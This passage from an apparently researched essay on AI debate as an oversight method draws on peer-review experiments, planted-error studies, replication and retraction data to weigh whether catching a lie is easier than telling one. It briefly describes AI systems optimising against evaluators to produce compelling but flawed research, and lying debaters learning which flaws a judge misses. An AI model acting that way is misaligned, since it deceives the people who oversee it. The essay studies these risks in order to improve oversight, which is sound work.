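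| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee did not | 96 | 580 |

The committees agreed on 679 papers, or 77%. But they turned down most of what they read, and two committees that drew names from a hat would also turn down many of the same papers. On average, each committee accepted 22.7%. If both had accepted that share at random, then:

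chance of agreeing = 0.227² + 0.773² ≈ 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65

So the referees' work raised agreement from 65%, the level expected by chance, to 77%, about a third of the way to perfect agreement. The table shows the other relevant comparisons, corrected for chance in the same way using the counts of papers.

| Decisions | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, accept or reject | 77.0% | 64.9% | 34% |
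| 2021, without withdrawn papers | 73.4% | 61.3% | 31% |
| 2021, talks and spotlights | 94.6% | 94.1% | 8% |
| 2014, accept or reject | 74.1% | 61.3% | 33% |

Leike's 94% agreement rate is almost entirely due to chance. One committee chose 29 papers for talks and spotlights, the other chose 25, and they had only three in common. The rate is high because each committee left out about 97% of the papers, and it would have been nearly as high if both had chosen at random.

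Correcting for chance also changes the comparison with OpenAI's raters. If those raters were choosing between two responses, chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Their 70–80% would then be 40–60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is better than the committees did.

The second row leaves out 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, because the committees never had to decide on them. Beygelzimer and colleagues count these papers as agreements, which is reasonable, since authors are more likely to withdraw a paper after bad reviews.

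The last row comes from an earlier version of the experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran in 2014. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits it. They sent about 170 of 1,678 submissions to two committees, which disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. The conference grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but the referees' consistency did not noticeably change.

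Leike is still right that the reviews contain information. In 2021 the two committees both accepted 99 papers, compared with about 46 if they had chosen at random. But each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Much of the disagreement was about borderline papers. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go either way, and if disagreements over those decisions count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16%. When Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed authors, co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better. Authors also put their chance of acceptance at about 70%, when the true rate was about 26%.

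This makes the experiments a poor test of whether referees can find mistakes. Two referees may agree that a proof is correct but disagree about whether it is interesting. The equivalent in a debate would be a judge who has decided which argument is sound and is then asked how interesting it is.

### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Cortes and Lawrence point out that consistency doesn't imply correctness. If each committee accepted the papers with the most references, the committees would agree perfectly, but their decisions would be worthless.

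If every paper had one correct decision, at least one committee was wrong about each of the 203 papers on which the two committees disagreed in 2021. That is at least 203 errors in 1,764 decisions, an average error rate of at least 11.5%. The experiment sets no useful upper limit, because both committees could have been wrong about any paper they agreed on.

Cortes and Lawrence even see some value in inconsistency between referees. If referees will make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that the same kind of paper doesn't get rejected everywhere. This matters for debate because a developer could use many copies of one model to predict human verdicts. The copies would agree very often, but they would also share their mistakes.

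To see where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence divided each referee's score into three parts:

score = quality that all referees see + the referee's general severity + the referee's own opinion of the paper

They fitted this model to about 6,000 scores. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After they corrected for some referees being stricter than others, about half of the remaining variation was therefore opinion that other referees didn't share. In a simulation with three such referees per paper, a second committee accepted about 63% of the papers that the first had accepted. Adding referees helped, but each additional one helped less.

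Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. For the 414 accepted papers, the referees' quality scores had no significant correlation with later citations (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none). For the 680 rejected papers they traced, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the referees were good at spotting weak papers and poor at spotting strong ones.

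Citations measure influence, and an influential paper can be wrong. The 2021 committees gave better evidence on errors when they told Beygelzimer and colleagues about their disagreements. In some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Four papers that one committee had accepted had what the organisers considered a fatal flaw, so the conference eventually rejected them. For two more papers, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

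Referees could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. One committee flagged 23 of the papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. A single committee evidently can't be relied on to notice a problem when there is one.

### Planting errors in manuscripts

Researchers can measure detection directly by putting errors into a paper and counting how many the referees report. The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, has done this several times. Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average.

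Godlee and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether anonymity affects the quality of reviews. They hid the authors' names from some referees and required some to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses referees found, and the group averages were between 1.7 and 2.1. But hiding the authors' names roughly halved the odds that a referee would recommend rejection, though the estimate was imprecise. So the names may have affected the referees' verdicts without affecting how many weaknesses they found.

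No referee found more than five of the eight errors. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, recalled in *The peer review drugs don’t work* (Times Higher Education) that a fifth of the referees found none. HowStuffWorks reports that share as 16% of those who replied.

Counts like these can be unfair to referees. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor at Oxford who had received the paper, answered Smith in a pair of letters to the editor by her and Wells. She had told the journal that the paper had several fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. She listed three and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a full list, but they never asked. She suspected that many other referees had also written just enough to get the paper rejected.

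This would be a good strategy in a debate, where Bob needs only one refutation that the judge accepts. If most referees behaved like Greenhalgh, a low count would be weak evidence of how well they can catch a lie.

A larger experiment lets us check her explanation. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) tested whether a workshop or a self-taught course would improve *BMJ* referees' reviewing. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) then analysed which errors the referees had found. The trial included 607 referees and three test papers, each with nine major and five minor errors.

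| Test paper | Major errors found, on average | Share of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.58 | 29% |
| 2 | 2.71 | 30% |
| 3 | 3.00 | 33% |

The error referees found most often was biased randomisation, one of the most basic flaws a randomised trial can have. Chance has to decide which patients get the treatment, because otherwise healthier patients may end up in the treatment group and make the treatment look better than it is. More than 60% of the referees who rejected a paper pointed out this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it.

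Referees who didn't reject the paper listed fewer errors than those who did. They should have listed more if counts were low only because referees stopped once they had found enough to reject the paper. Greenhalgh's explanation may well be right about her own review and many others, but it can't explain the referees who missed a basic flaw and didn't reject the paper.

Several referees should find more errors than one, but how many more depends on whether they miss the same ones. If each referee had a 30% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others, three referees would find 1 − 0.7³, or about 66% of the errors. Suppose instead that half the errors are easy, with a 55% chance of detection, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. A single referee still finds 30% on average, but three referees find only about 53%, because they catch 91% of the easy errors and 14% of the hard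 ones. These detection rates are invented to illustrate a real problem, and an author who wanted to hide a flaw would choose a hard one.

According to ASAPbio's summary of the trial, both groups of trained referees found more major errors than the control group at first, but the difference had disappeared six months later. Trained referees were also more likely to recommend rejection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pooled this trial with three others, found no effect of training on the quality of reports, although the trials differed a lot and the estimate was uncertain. It also reports that the *BMJ* referees took just under two hours on average, whether or not they had trained.

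Referees don't seem to do better with the errors that authors make by accident than with planted ones, though the two kinds might differ. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real randomised trials in which referees identified only a fifth of the deficiencies in the trial reports.

A referee's effort also depends on whether they like the conclusion. In another experiment, researchers wrote two versions of a manuscript that differed only in whether the main result was positive or negative. 98% of the referees recommended publishing the positive version, while at one journal only 71% recommended the negative one. Both versions contained the same deliberate mistakes, but the referees found more of them in the negative version. A debater who wins by refuting the opponent has a reason to look hard at any conclusion, so debate might avoid this weakness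 of peer review.

The planted-error results are discouraging for the refutation claim. Adding a flaw to a finished paper takes little work, and experts who read for two hours missed about two thirds of the major flaws. But these experts had no reason to suspect deception and nothing to gain by finding it. A debater in Bob's position would know that Alice might be lying and would win by proving it. The experiments don't measure how easily errors get past a critic with that motivation.

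### When the author answers back

The planted-error studies also end with the referee's report, whereas a debate would continue with the author's reply. The nearest equivalent at a conference is the period when authors respond to reviews.

The 2021 experiment provides some indirect evidence about whether these responses help. Beygelzimer and colleagues compared the two committees' average scores before and after the authors responded and the referees discussed the papers. If the exchange had cleared up misunderstandings, the committees' scores should have agreed more, but the correlation between them rose only from 0.575 to 0.586.

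Responses could still have had an effect, because a convincing reply might have raised both committees' scores by the same amount and left the correlation unchanged. Authors also didn't treat the committees equally, although the organisers had asked them to respond to each set of reviews independently. For 50 papers, they commented only on the copy with the higher scores, and some told the organisers that they weren't going to write a detailed response for the other. Only two of these 50 papers were accepted.

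After the conference announced its decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and discussion of any paper on which the two committees had disagreed. The chairs gave feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7% the chair said the other committee had been right.

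That rate of persuasion is low, given that some of these disagreements were about incorrect proofs and other errors that one side had missed. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that opinions are hard to change once formed. They also point out that the chairs who responded may have been more careful and made better decisions to begin with. A debate judge would at least hear both sides before having to defend a decision in public.

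### AI critics and planted flaws

AI systems could do some of the work that referees do badly. Leike argued in his 2023 talk that a person who struggles to find a bug in a large program can fairly easily check a reported bug if a model points to the line and gives an input that makes the program fail. The person would then be judging a criticism, which is less work than producing one.

He proposed to measure the benefit with planted flaws, much as the *BMJ* had done with its referees:

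1. Take a real request and a model's response to it.
2. Add a flaw that is subtle enough for people to have trouble finding it.
3. Show each evaluator either the original or the flawed response, but never both.
4. Let some evaluators use an AI assistant, and compare how often the two groups find the flaw.

OpenAI had already tried something like this with summaries. Some were written by a model, some by people, and some by people who deliberately included a subtle flaw. Evaluators who could read a model's criticisms found more flaws in all three kinds. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* puts the overall improvement at 50%, which Leike considered surprisingly strong for a model that wasn't superhuman. But he suspected that the evaluators might not have been very careful without the model's help.

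An audience member at the talk worried that evaluators in such a test might learn to recognise altered responses rather than find the flaws in them. Leike agreed that this could be hard to rule out. If an AI system had planted the flaw, an AI assistant might also recognise it as the kind that AI systems plant. The assistant would then look more useful in the test than it would be for finding errors that nobody had planted.

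A model may also detect a flaw that it can't or doesn't explain. OpenAI's researchers measured this as the gap between how well a model could tell good responses from flawed ones and how well its written criticisms identified the flaws. The gap was smaller than Leike had expected, but he found it worrying that it didn't shrink as models got larger. Bob could lose a debate if he could tell that Alice was wrong but couldn't show the judge where, as happens with an obfuscated argument.

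False alarms are a separate problem because someone has to check them. Suppose an AI referee raises 20 objections to a paper, one of which is correct, and a person needs 15 minutes to check each. Checking them all takes five hours, while Leike allows three for a whole review. Leike acknowledged in the talk that even with code, the proof that a bug exists may be a complicated test that itself needs checking. Knowing what share of errors an AI referee finds is therefore of little use to an editor who doesn't also know how often it raises false alarms.

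In debate, the opponent can answer a false alarm, which should save the judge some work. But the judge still has to decide whether the answer is adequate, and a debater can stall by raising new objections.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions from unpublished NeurIPS work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. These researchers knew far more about the questions than an ordinary referee would. It is much less certain that four referees with three hours each would have rejected the results.

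### How much easier evaluation has to be

Rightly dismissing a bad paper within an hour only requires telling bad papers from the rest, so people who have often done it may think evaluation is easier than it is. A person who relies on AI systems for research also needs to tell adequate work from excellent work, and work that looks excellent from work that is. The citation figures from 2014 suggest that referees are better at identifying bad papers than at making these finer distinctions.

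Finding out whether a result is any good can take far longer than 12 hours. In psychology, researchers spent years following up unreliable findings before attempts to repeat them failed. In machine learning, researchers spent a year and dozens of papers comparing DPO and PPO, two popular ways of training language models on human preferences, without settling which was better. Neither case required anyone to be dishonest. If evaluating a paper includes the later work that builds on it or tries to and fails, the comparison between 12 hours and 1,000 leaves out most of the work.

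Leike argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anybody else, and every AI developer would have to find the solution independently. This is a good argument that evaluation is sometimes easier. But people can take several years to become convinced of a result, by using it, testing it and failing to break it, and the plan to check large amounts of AI research depends on evaluation being fast.

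The principle can therefore be true and still not help much. It would be enough for Leike's plan if evaluating research took a hundredth of the effort of doing it and were nearly always right. If evaluation took only a little less effort, or took less effort because it missed most errors, people could not supervise much more research than they could do themselves. The *BMJ* referees certainly spent far less time than it takes to run a clinical trial, but that was partly because they overlooked so much.

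How much this matters depends on what people do with the research. A laboratory that can run many AI researchers at once could pursue several ideas in parallel and find out later which were mistaken, as science does. It could tolerate a fairly unreliable first evaluation as long as no single mistake was a disaster. But a safety measure for a dangerous system has to work before anyone relies on it, so errors found later may be found too late.

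One of Leike's own examples is a market in which evaluation fails. Buyers can compare two smartphones without being able to build one, but they can't tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what its label promises, because testing it takes expensive laboratory equipment. He says such markets often fill up with poor products as a result. Referees who can't inspect an author's data or repeat the experiment are in a similar position to supplement buyers.

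In his talk, Leike said that AI assistance might, at one level, let people accept alignment research that has no flaw they could confirm if someone pointed it out. At the next level, it might let them accept research that no other research of that quality refutes. This approach has the same structure as a debate and the same weakness, because someone has to find a flaw before anyone can confirm it. The referees who overlooked biased randomisation would presumably have recognised it at once if another referee had mentioned it.

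Leike's warning about work built to deceive applies here too. He illustrates it with the simple exploits against superhuman Go programs. He also expects that if AI systems train against any measure of good alignment research for long enough, they will produce work that looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed. He thinks such measures can still be useful for a while.

Authors already optimise their papers for referees to some extent, since they want to get published. But most of them also want to be right, and they can't study their few referees in advance. A debater in training would face the same judge, or a model of that judge, repeatedly, and could learn which kinds of flaw the judge tends to miss.

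## How science corrects errors after publication

Once a paper is out, it faces many more critics than the few referees who approved it. Other researchers may repeat the experiment, ask for the data, or try to build on the result and find they can't. If they convince the journal that the paper is seriously wrong, it can publish a correction or retract the paper, which tells readers not to rely on it.

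People who say that scientists expose each other's errors probably have this slower process in mind rather than three hours of refereeing. Unlike most debates, it can also end with new evidence. If two psychologists disagree about how people behave in some experiment, either of them can recruit more people and run it again, and neither controls the result.

### Repeating the experiment

SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is the largest recent attempt to measure how often published results hold up when checked. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), from one branch of the programme, tested 274 claims from 164 papers. The papers appeared in 54 journals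 between 2009 and 2018, in fields from economics to education. The typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

The replications found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original for 49.3% of the papers, no significant effect for 40.4%, and a significant effect in the opposite direction for 9.7%. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so the typical effect shrank from about 6% of the variation to 1%.

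Older projects had similar results. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, led by the psychologist Brian Nosek, published its attempt to repeat 100 psychology experiments. The New York Times (2026) reports that 39% matched the original results, and that in a later project, fewer than half of 50 cancer biology experiments did.

A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false. The second study may have missed a real effect by chance, or circumstances may have changed. Tyner and colleagues ask whether someone repeating a 2009 experiment about President Obama should use Obama again or the current president. They also tested only positive results, which favours studies that overestimated an effect by chance, so the replications were bound to find somewhat smaller effects on average.

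Researchers have no agreed way to decide whether a replication succeeded. The team applied 13 methods, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one replication of typical size often contain too little information for a definite conclusion. When he combined each original with its replication and corrected for likely bias in the original, he could reject the hypothesis of no effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of cases, depending on the method. A new observation is harder to dispute than an opinion, but it is much less decisive than the score in a game of Go.

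Experts could often have predicted which findings would fail to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, discuss prediction markets in which researchers had bet on the outcomes of three replication projects before the results were in. The bets predicted the outcomes well, and the statistical power of the original studies didn't fully explain why. Yet referees and editors with similar expertise had accepted the papers. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, though their data can't confirm it.

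This is some of the better evidence from science in favour of debate. Experts apparently knew more about which results were unreliable than peer review had revealed. A bet rewards people for being right about that, and so does a debate, provided that the judge recognises a good criticism.

### Asking for the data

Rerunning a paper's analysis on its original data takes less work than repeating the experiment. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried this with 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. Starting from the final dataset, 58.2% of the articles were fully reproducible, compared with only 28.4% when the teams started from the raw data. Another 37.3% weren't reproducible at all from the raw data.

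The gap comes from everything researchers do before the final analysis, such as cleaning the data and deciding whom to exclude. When these steps can't be reconstructed, it is often only because nobody wrote them down properly. But a critic who has to accept the final dataset can't check any of them, much as a debater couldn't challenge an opponent's first ten statements if the rules treated them as settled.

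A request for data can be enough to get a paper retracted. In May 2020 the *Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a study by Mehra and colleagues linking the drug hydroxychloroquine to higher death rates among Covid-19 patients. A company called Surgisphere had supplied the records, supposedly from hundreds of hospitals. Other researchers found the figures implausible and asked to see the data. When the company wouldn't release the full dataset to independent reviewers, three of the four authors retracted the paper, less than two weeks after publication. *Slaying the Undead* (Joëts and Mignon, 2025) reports that the paper still had 1,872 citations by February 2025, though some of those presumably discuss the scandal.

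### How long a retraction takes

Two weeks is exceptionally fast. Joëts and Mignon studied 25,480 retracted research articles and found a median of 640 days between publication and retraction. Some very long delays raised the mean to 1,045 days. A quarter of the articles took more than 1,387 days to be retracted, and one took 81 years. Retractions for serious misconduct, such as inventing data, took longer than average. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) analyzed 46,087 retractions and found that publishers' median delays ranged from weeks to years.

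All these figures leave out papers that deserve retraction but haven't been caught, so the true average time to discover a serious error must be longer, by an unknown amount.

Retraction is also rare. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, found that journals had retracted about 0.12% of the papers published in 2021. The rate has doubled roughly every 5.6 years since 1992, which could reflect more misconduct, better detection or both, but it is still far smaller than the share of social science results that fail to replicate. Most papers with such results don't deserve retraction, because their authors honestly reported what they found. These papers stay in the literature, and readers have to learn elsewhere that the results are doubtful.

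### The MMR paper

The *Lancet* took 12 years to retract the best-known medical fraud of recent decades. In February 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and 12 co-authors reported in the journal that 12 children had developed normally before losing skills such as speech, and that they had also developed bowel disease. The parents of eight had linked the first symptoms to the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Wakefield and his co-authors acknowledged that they hadn't proved a connection, but at a press conference he recommended giving the three vaccines separately, and vaccination rates in Britain fell.

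Specialists doubted the paper from the start, and the same issue of the journal carried a sceptical commentary. The paper described twelve children who had come to one hospital and had no comparison group, so it could show very little about a vaccine that nearly every child received. In 1999 a London team led by Brent Taylor studied 498 autistic children and found no sign that the vaccine had caused their condition. A Danish study of 537,303 children, published in 2002, found that those who had received the vaccine were no more likely to develop autism than those who hadn't.

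This evidence refuted the suggestion that the vaccine was causing autism on any large scale, but it couldn't show that anybody had been dishonest, because an accurate report on 12 unusual children could have been just as misleading.

A journalist, Brian Deer, brought the dishonesty to light. In 2004 he reported in the *Sunday Times* that Wakefield had received money through a lawyer who was preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers, and that some of the children were involved in the case. Ten of the 12 co-authors then withdrew the paper's interpretation, but the paper stayed in the journal. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, began a hearing in 2007 that brought out details of the children's medical histories. In January 2010 its panel found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly. The *Lancet* retracted the paper a few days later, citing false statements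 about how the children were recruited and about ethical approval.

In 2011 the *BMJ* published Deer's comparison of the paper with the children's medical records. The paper described all 12 children as previously normal, but the records showed earlier concerns about five of them. Three of the nine children it reported as having regressive autism had no autism diagnosis. Fiona Godlee, who had run the *BMJ*'s first planted-error experiment and was now its editor, called the paper fraudulent. Wakefield has always denied this. Lab Manager, a magazine for laboratory staff, still uses his study as an example of how one inaccurate paper can do harm for decades.

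How long the correction took depends on what counts as one. Good evidence against the paper's conclusion arrived within one to four years. Proof that the paper's description of the children was false took more than a decade, because it depended on confidential records that no referee or rival researcher could see. The shorter period is the fairer comparison for debate, because the refutation claim is only about getting a wrong answer rejected. But the evidence against the conclusion came from half a million children, and a debater limited to the original 12 would have had much less to offer.

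### Whether refuted results lose influence

A refuted error can persist if readers never hear about the refutation. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared citations of 80 papers from the three replication projects. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated. For comparison, the average paper in the psychology journals involved received 3 to 6 a year, and the average paper in *Nature* or *Science* received around 40. The gap hardly changed after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations of the papers that failed to replicate acknowledged the failure.

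Other studies have found some decline in citations after a failed replication. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated an average decline of 14% over 14 years. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, a study of 98 articles from selective psychology journals, estimated a decline of 5% to 9%, too small to distinguish from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles citing the originals also cited the replication. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* found only a small drop in favourable citations, even after several laboratories together had strongly contradicted a famous result.

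All four studies are consistent with a modest decline in citations, even though their results seem to conflict. The margin of error in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's estimate allows for papers that failed to replicate losing up to about three citations a year relative to those that replicated. Wallrich and Röseler (2026), in *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?*, are now studying the question with a database of more than 1,000 replications.

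Part of the problem is that, without a central list of replications, readers have to search for them by hand, as the Research on Research Institute's *Did you know this study was replicated?* points out. Corrections can also be slow to reach lay readers. Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers* describes a study of 1,181 citations of retracted papers in Wikipedia. When editors had added the citation before the retraction, the median time to correct it was 3.68 years.

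Debate avoids this problem almost entirely. The judge reads the reply immediately after the claim, and if Alice's evidence has failed to replicate, Bob will say so because it wins him the debate.

### What a refutation costs

In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. His remark, now known as Brandolini's law, is almost exactly the reverse of the refutation claim. But it wasn't based on measurement, and the factor of ten is a figure of speech.

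Sample sizes give a rough idea of the real ratio in science.

| Original study | Size of the original | Size of the check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE, median | 206 | 545 | 2.6 |
| "The Illusion of Control" (1975) | about 635 | over 10,800 | 17 |
| Wakefield's MMR paper | 12 | 537,303 | about 45,000 |

The second row comes from the Good Science Project's *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication*, which describes a famous psychology paper by Ellen Langer and a 2021 replication that failed to support it.

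The number of participants is an imperfect measure of effort. The Danish team used existing national registers, which took far less work than examining half a million children, and people who repeat an experiment don't have to design it. The last two rows are also well-known extremes. The SCORE figure is more representative, but it includes replications that succeeded, so it measures the effort of checking any claim, right or wrong.

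There is a statistical reason why checking a published result takes a larger study than producing it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r* at the usual threshold, a study needs roughly this many participants:

n ≈ (2.8 / r)²

A critic needs about 125 people to test for a correlation of 0.25. Suppose the critic tests that many and finds nothing. The original author can reply that the effect is real but smaller, perhaps 0.10, and the critic now needs 784 people. If the author then lowers the claim to 0.05, the critic needs 3,136. Halving the claimed correlation takes the author one sentence, but it quadruples the number of people the critic has to test.

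Refuting the original claim of 0.25 took little work. It became laborious because the author could change the claim, so requiring authors to state their claims beforehand removes part of the asymmetry. Liars also did worse in the handwritten-digit experiment when they had to commit beforehand.

Even if Brandolini's law held, lying wouldn't necessarily win a debate. Suppose each debater gets ten statements, and a lie takes one statement to tell and ten to refute. Alice tells ten lies, and Bob can refute only one. Bob wins if the judge rejects the answer of anyone caught in a clear falsehood, but Alice wins nine to one if the judge counts unanswered points. If a refutation took eleven statements, Bob couldn't finish even one and would lose under either rule.

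A flaw that is hard to find can still be easy to explain. Bob may need hours of computation to find a programming error that he can then demonstrate in one line. If finding flaws always took ten times as much computation as hiding them, developers could give Bob ten times as much. That wouldn't work if the ratio kept growing with each round, as it does in Barnes's prime-number example. We can't tell from the science figures whether the ratio would grow as debaters become more capable, which is what matters most for supervising stronger systems.

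### When rivals agree on a test

Scientists can make it harder to retreat from a failed prediction by agreeing on the test before anyone sees the data. In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories design an experiment together and write down which results would count against each theory. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, published such an agreement about two theories of consciousness. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported the results in *Nature*.

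According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how much a network influences itself as a whole. Its supporters expect to find the relevant network towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely. Its supporters consider the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, central to this process and expect a burst of activity there called ignition.

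The experiment had 256 participants, who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned the brains of 120 participants with functional MRI and recorded magnetic fields from the brains of another 102. The other 34 were patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

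| | Integrated information | Global workspace | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain represents the image | Mainly at the back | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Both areas showed the type of image, but the prefrontal cortex showed little about which way it faced |
| How long the activity lasts | As long as the image | A burst when the image appears and another when it vanishes | Lasting activity at the back, and no second burst in the prefrontal cortex |
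| Which areas work in step | Areas at the back, throughout | The prefrontal cortex and image-specific areas, briefly | The planned measure supported neither theory |

Each theory failed a test that its own supporters had accepted as important. Workspace theorists had predicted a second burst of activity when an image vanished, because its disappearance changes what a person is conscious of, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. The same images had produced strong responses when they first appeared, so faulty equipment is an unlikely explanation. Integrated information theorists had predicted lasting synchrony at the back of the brain, but the researchers found only brief synchrony.

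Both sides could still dispute the results. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered most for the synchrony test, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. A second measure of synchrony, which wasn't part of the agreed test, gave results that fitted workspace theory. Ferrante and colleagues also acknowledge that each theory combines an abstract core with a proposal about where in the brain to look. A theorist can therefore revise the proposal and keep the core.

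They declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence, publishing the rival theorists' interpretations alongside their own. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that we learn more from the result about the limits of the measurements than about the theories. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) set out a further test of the same two theories, in monkeys and mice.

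Because of the advance agreement, nobody could claim afterwards that workspace theory had never predicted a second burst. But the experiment settled only whether the predictions were right, and people still had to judge what their failure meant for the theories. Similarly, in a debate, Bob may prove beyond doubt that one of Alice's statements is false, and the judge may still not know whether her answer depends on it.

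### When one correct person is enough

Sometimes a single person with the right answer does convince everyone else. The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis studied when this happens in "Demonstrability and social combination processes on mathematical intellective tasks" (1986). They gave students mathematical problems to solve alone and then in groups of five. A group with even one correct member usually gave the correct answer, a pattern that psychologists call "truth wins". Laughlin and Ellis proposed four conditions for it:

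1. The group agrees on a system for settling the question, such as arithmetic.
2. There is enough information to find the answer within that system.
3. The members who are wrong know the system well enough to recognise the right answer when they see it.
4. The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

The judge in the prime-counting debate easily meets the third condition, since anyone who knows what a prime is can see that 3 × 5 makes 15. The other conditions also hold. A layperson judging a debate about consciousness would be much worse off. Experts disagree about how to weigh a failed prediction, so there is no agreed system for the judge to learn, and the available measurements don't settle the matter.

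Many realistic debates would fall between these cases. An established field such as pharmacology may have a system and enough data, so the first two conditions hold among experts. The third is harder to meet, because people want debate for questions beyond the judge's expertise. The debaters can try to meet it by narrowing the dispute to a step that the judge does understand. That works if such a step exists and the judge can see how it bears on the whole question.

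An honest debater as capable as the liar should meet most of the fourth condition, because training gives it a strong motive to demonstrate the truth. But a limit on the number of statements may leave it too little time to do so.

The four conditions also leave out motive. The students who had the wrong answer wanted the right one, and gave up their own once they saw a better argument. A lying debater gains by refusing to concede, and by making the judge doubt a demonstration that would otherwise be clear. "Truth wins" in a cooperative group is therefore weaker evidence for debate than it sounds, even on mathematical problems.

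### Comparing science with debate

| | Science after publication | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who looks for errors | Anyone interested, and often nobody | One opponent, always present |
| The critic's ability | Varies | Equal to the author's |
| The critic's reward | Usually small | Victory |
| New observations | Common | Only if the rules allow them |
| Time | Weeks to decades | A fixed number of statements |
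| Audience | Mostly experts | One judge, who may know little |

Debate's greatest advantage is that every answer can get a critic, because a developer can produce a second copy of a model for every question, at least during training. In science, most papers never receive a serious attempt at replication. SCORE existed partly to make such attempts, but of 1,500 eligible papers, its teams started work on 198 and finished 164. The main obstacles were time, cost and finding researchers with the right skills.

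Critics are also rewarded much better in debate than in science. Tyner and colleagues describe a research culture that prizes novelty and discourages correcting errors. A critic can gain little even from a published replication. According to the Good Science Project, the 2021 replication of Langer's study received 42 citations in four years, while the original still receives about 200 a year. In debate, Bob's reward for a good refutation would be as large as Alice's for an equally good answer.

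Science has critics who think differently from a paper's author, whereas two copies of one model share their blind spots. The researchers who doubted Wakefield included epidemiologists, and a reporter using different methods uncovered the false statements. Debate could copy some of this variety by using models from different developers, but then the two sides would not be guaranteed to be equally skilled.

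Scientists can also wait, and a claim that survives a year of clever argument may fail when somebody tries to use it. Many of the people following the dispute will understand the methods, so a critic can point out that a study has no control group without explaining what one is. In a debate with a lay judge, a debater has to fit that explanation into the same few statements as the criticism.

Debaters can use new evidence too. Kovařík and Carey's model of debate ends with the judge carrying out an experiment. The rules could go further and require debaters to name in advance an observation on which their answers differ, as the consciousness researchers did. If the question is whether a program has a certain bug, the judge can run the program and know within seconds. For the theories of consciousness, more than two years passed between the published protocol and the published results. If the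 question is whether an AI system will still behave well once it has much more power, the decisive observation might come too late to be useful.

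## What judged debates in natural language show

Since 2022, several research groups have held debates in ordinary language on questions with known answers and counted how often the judge chose correctly. Most compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The experimenters make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser does no better than chance.

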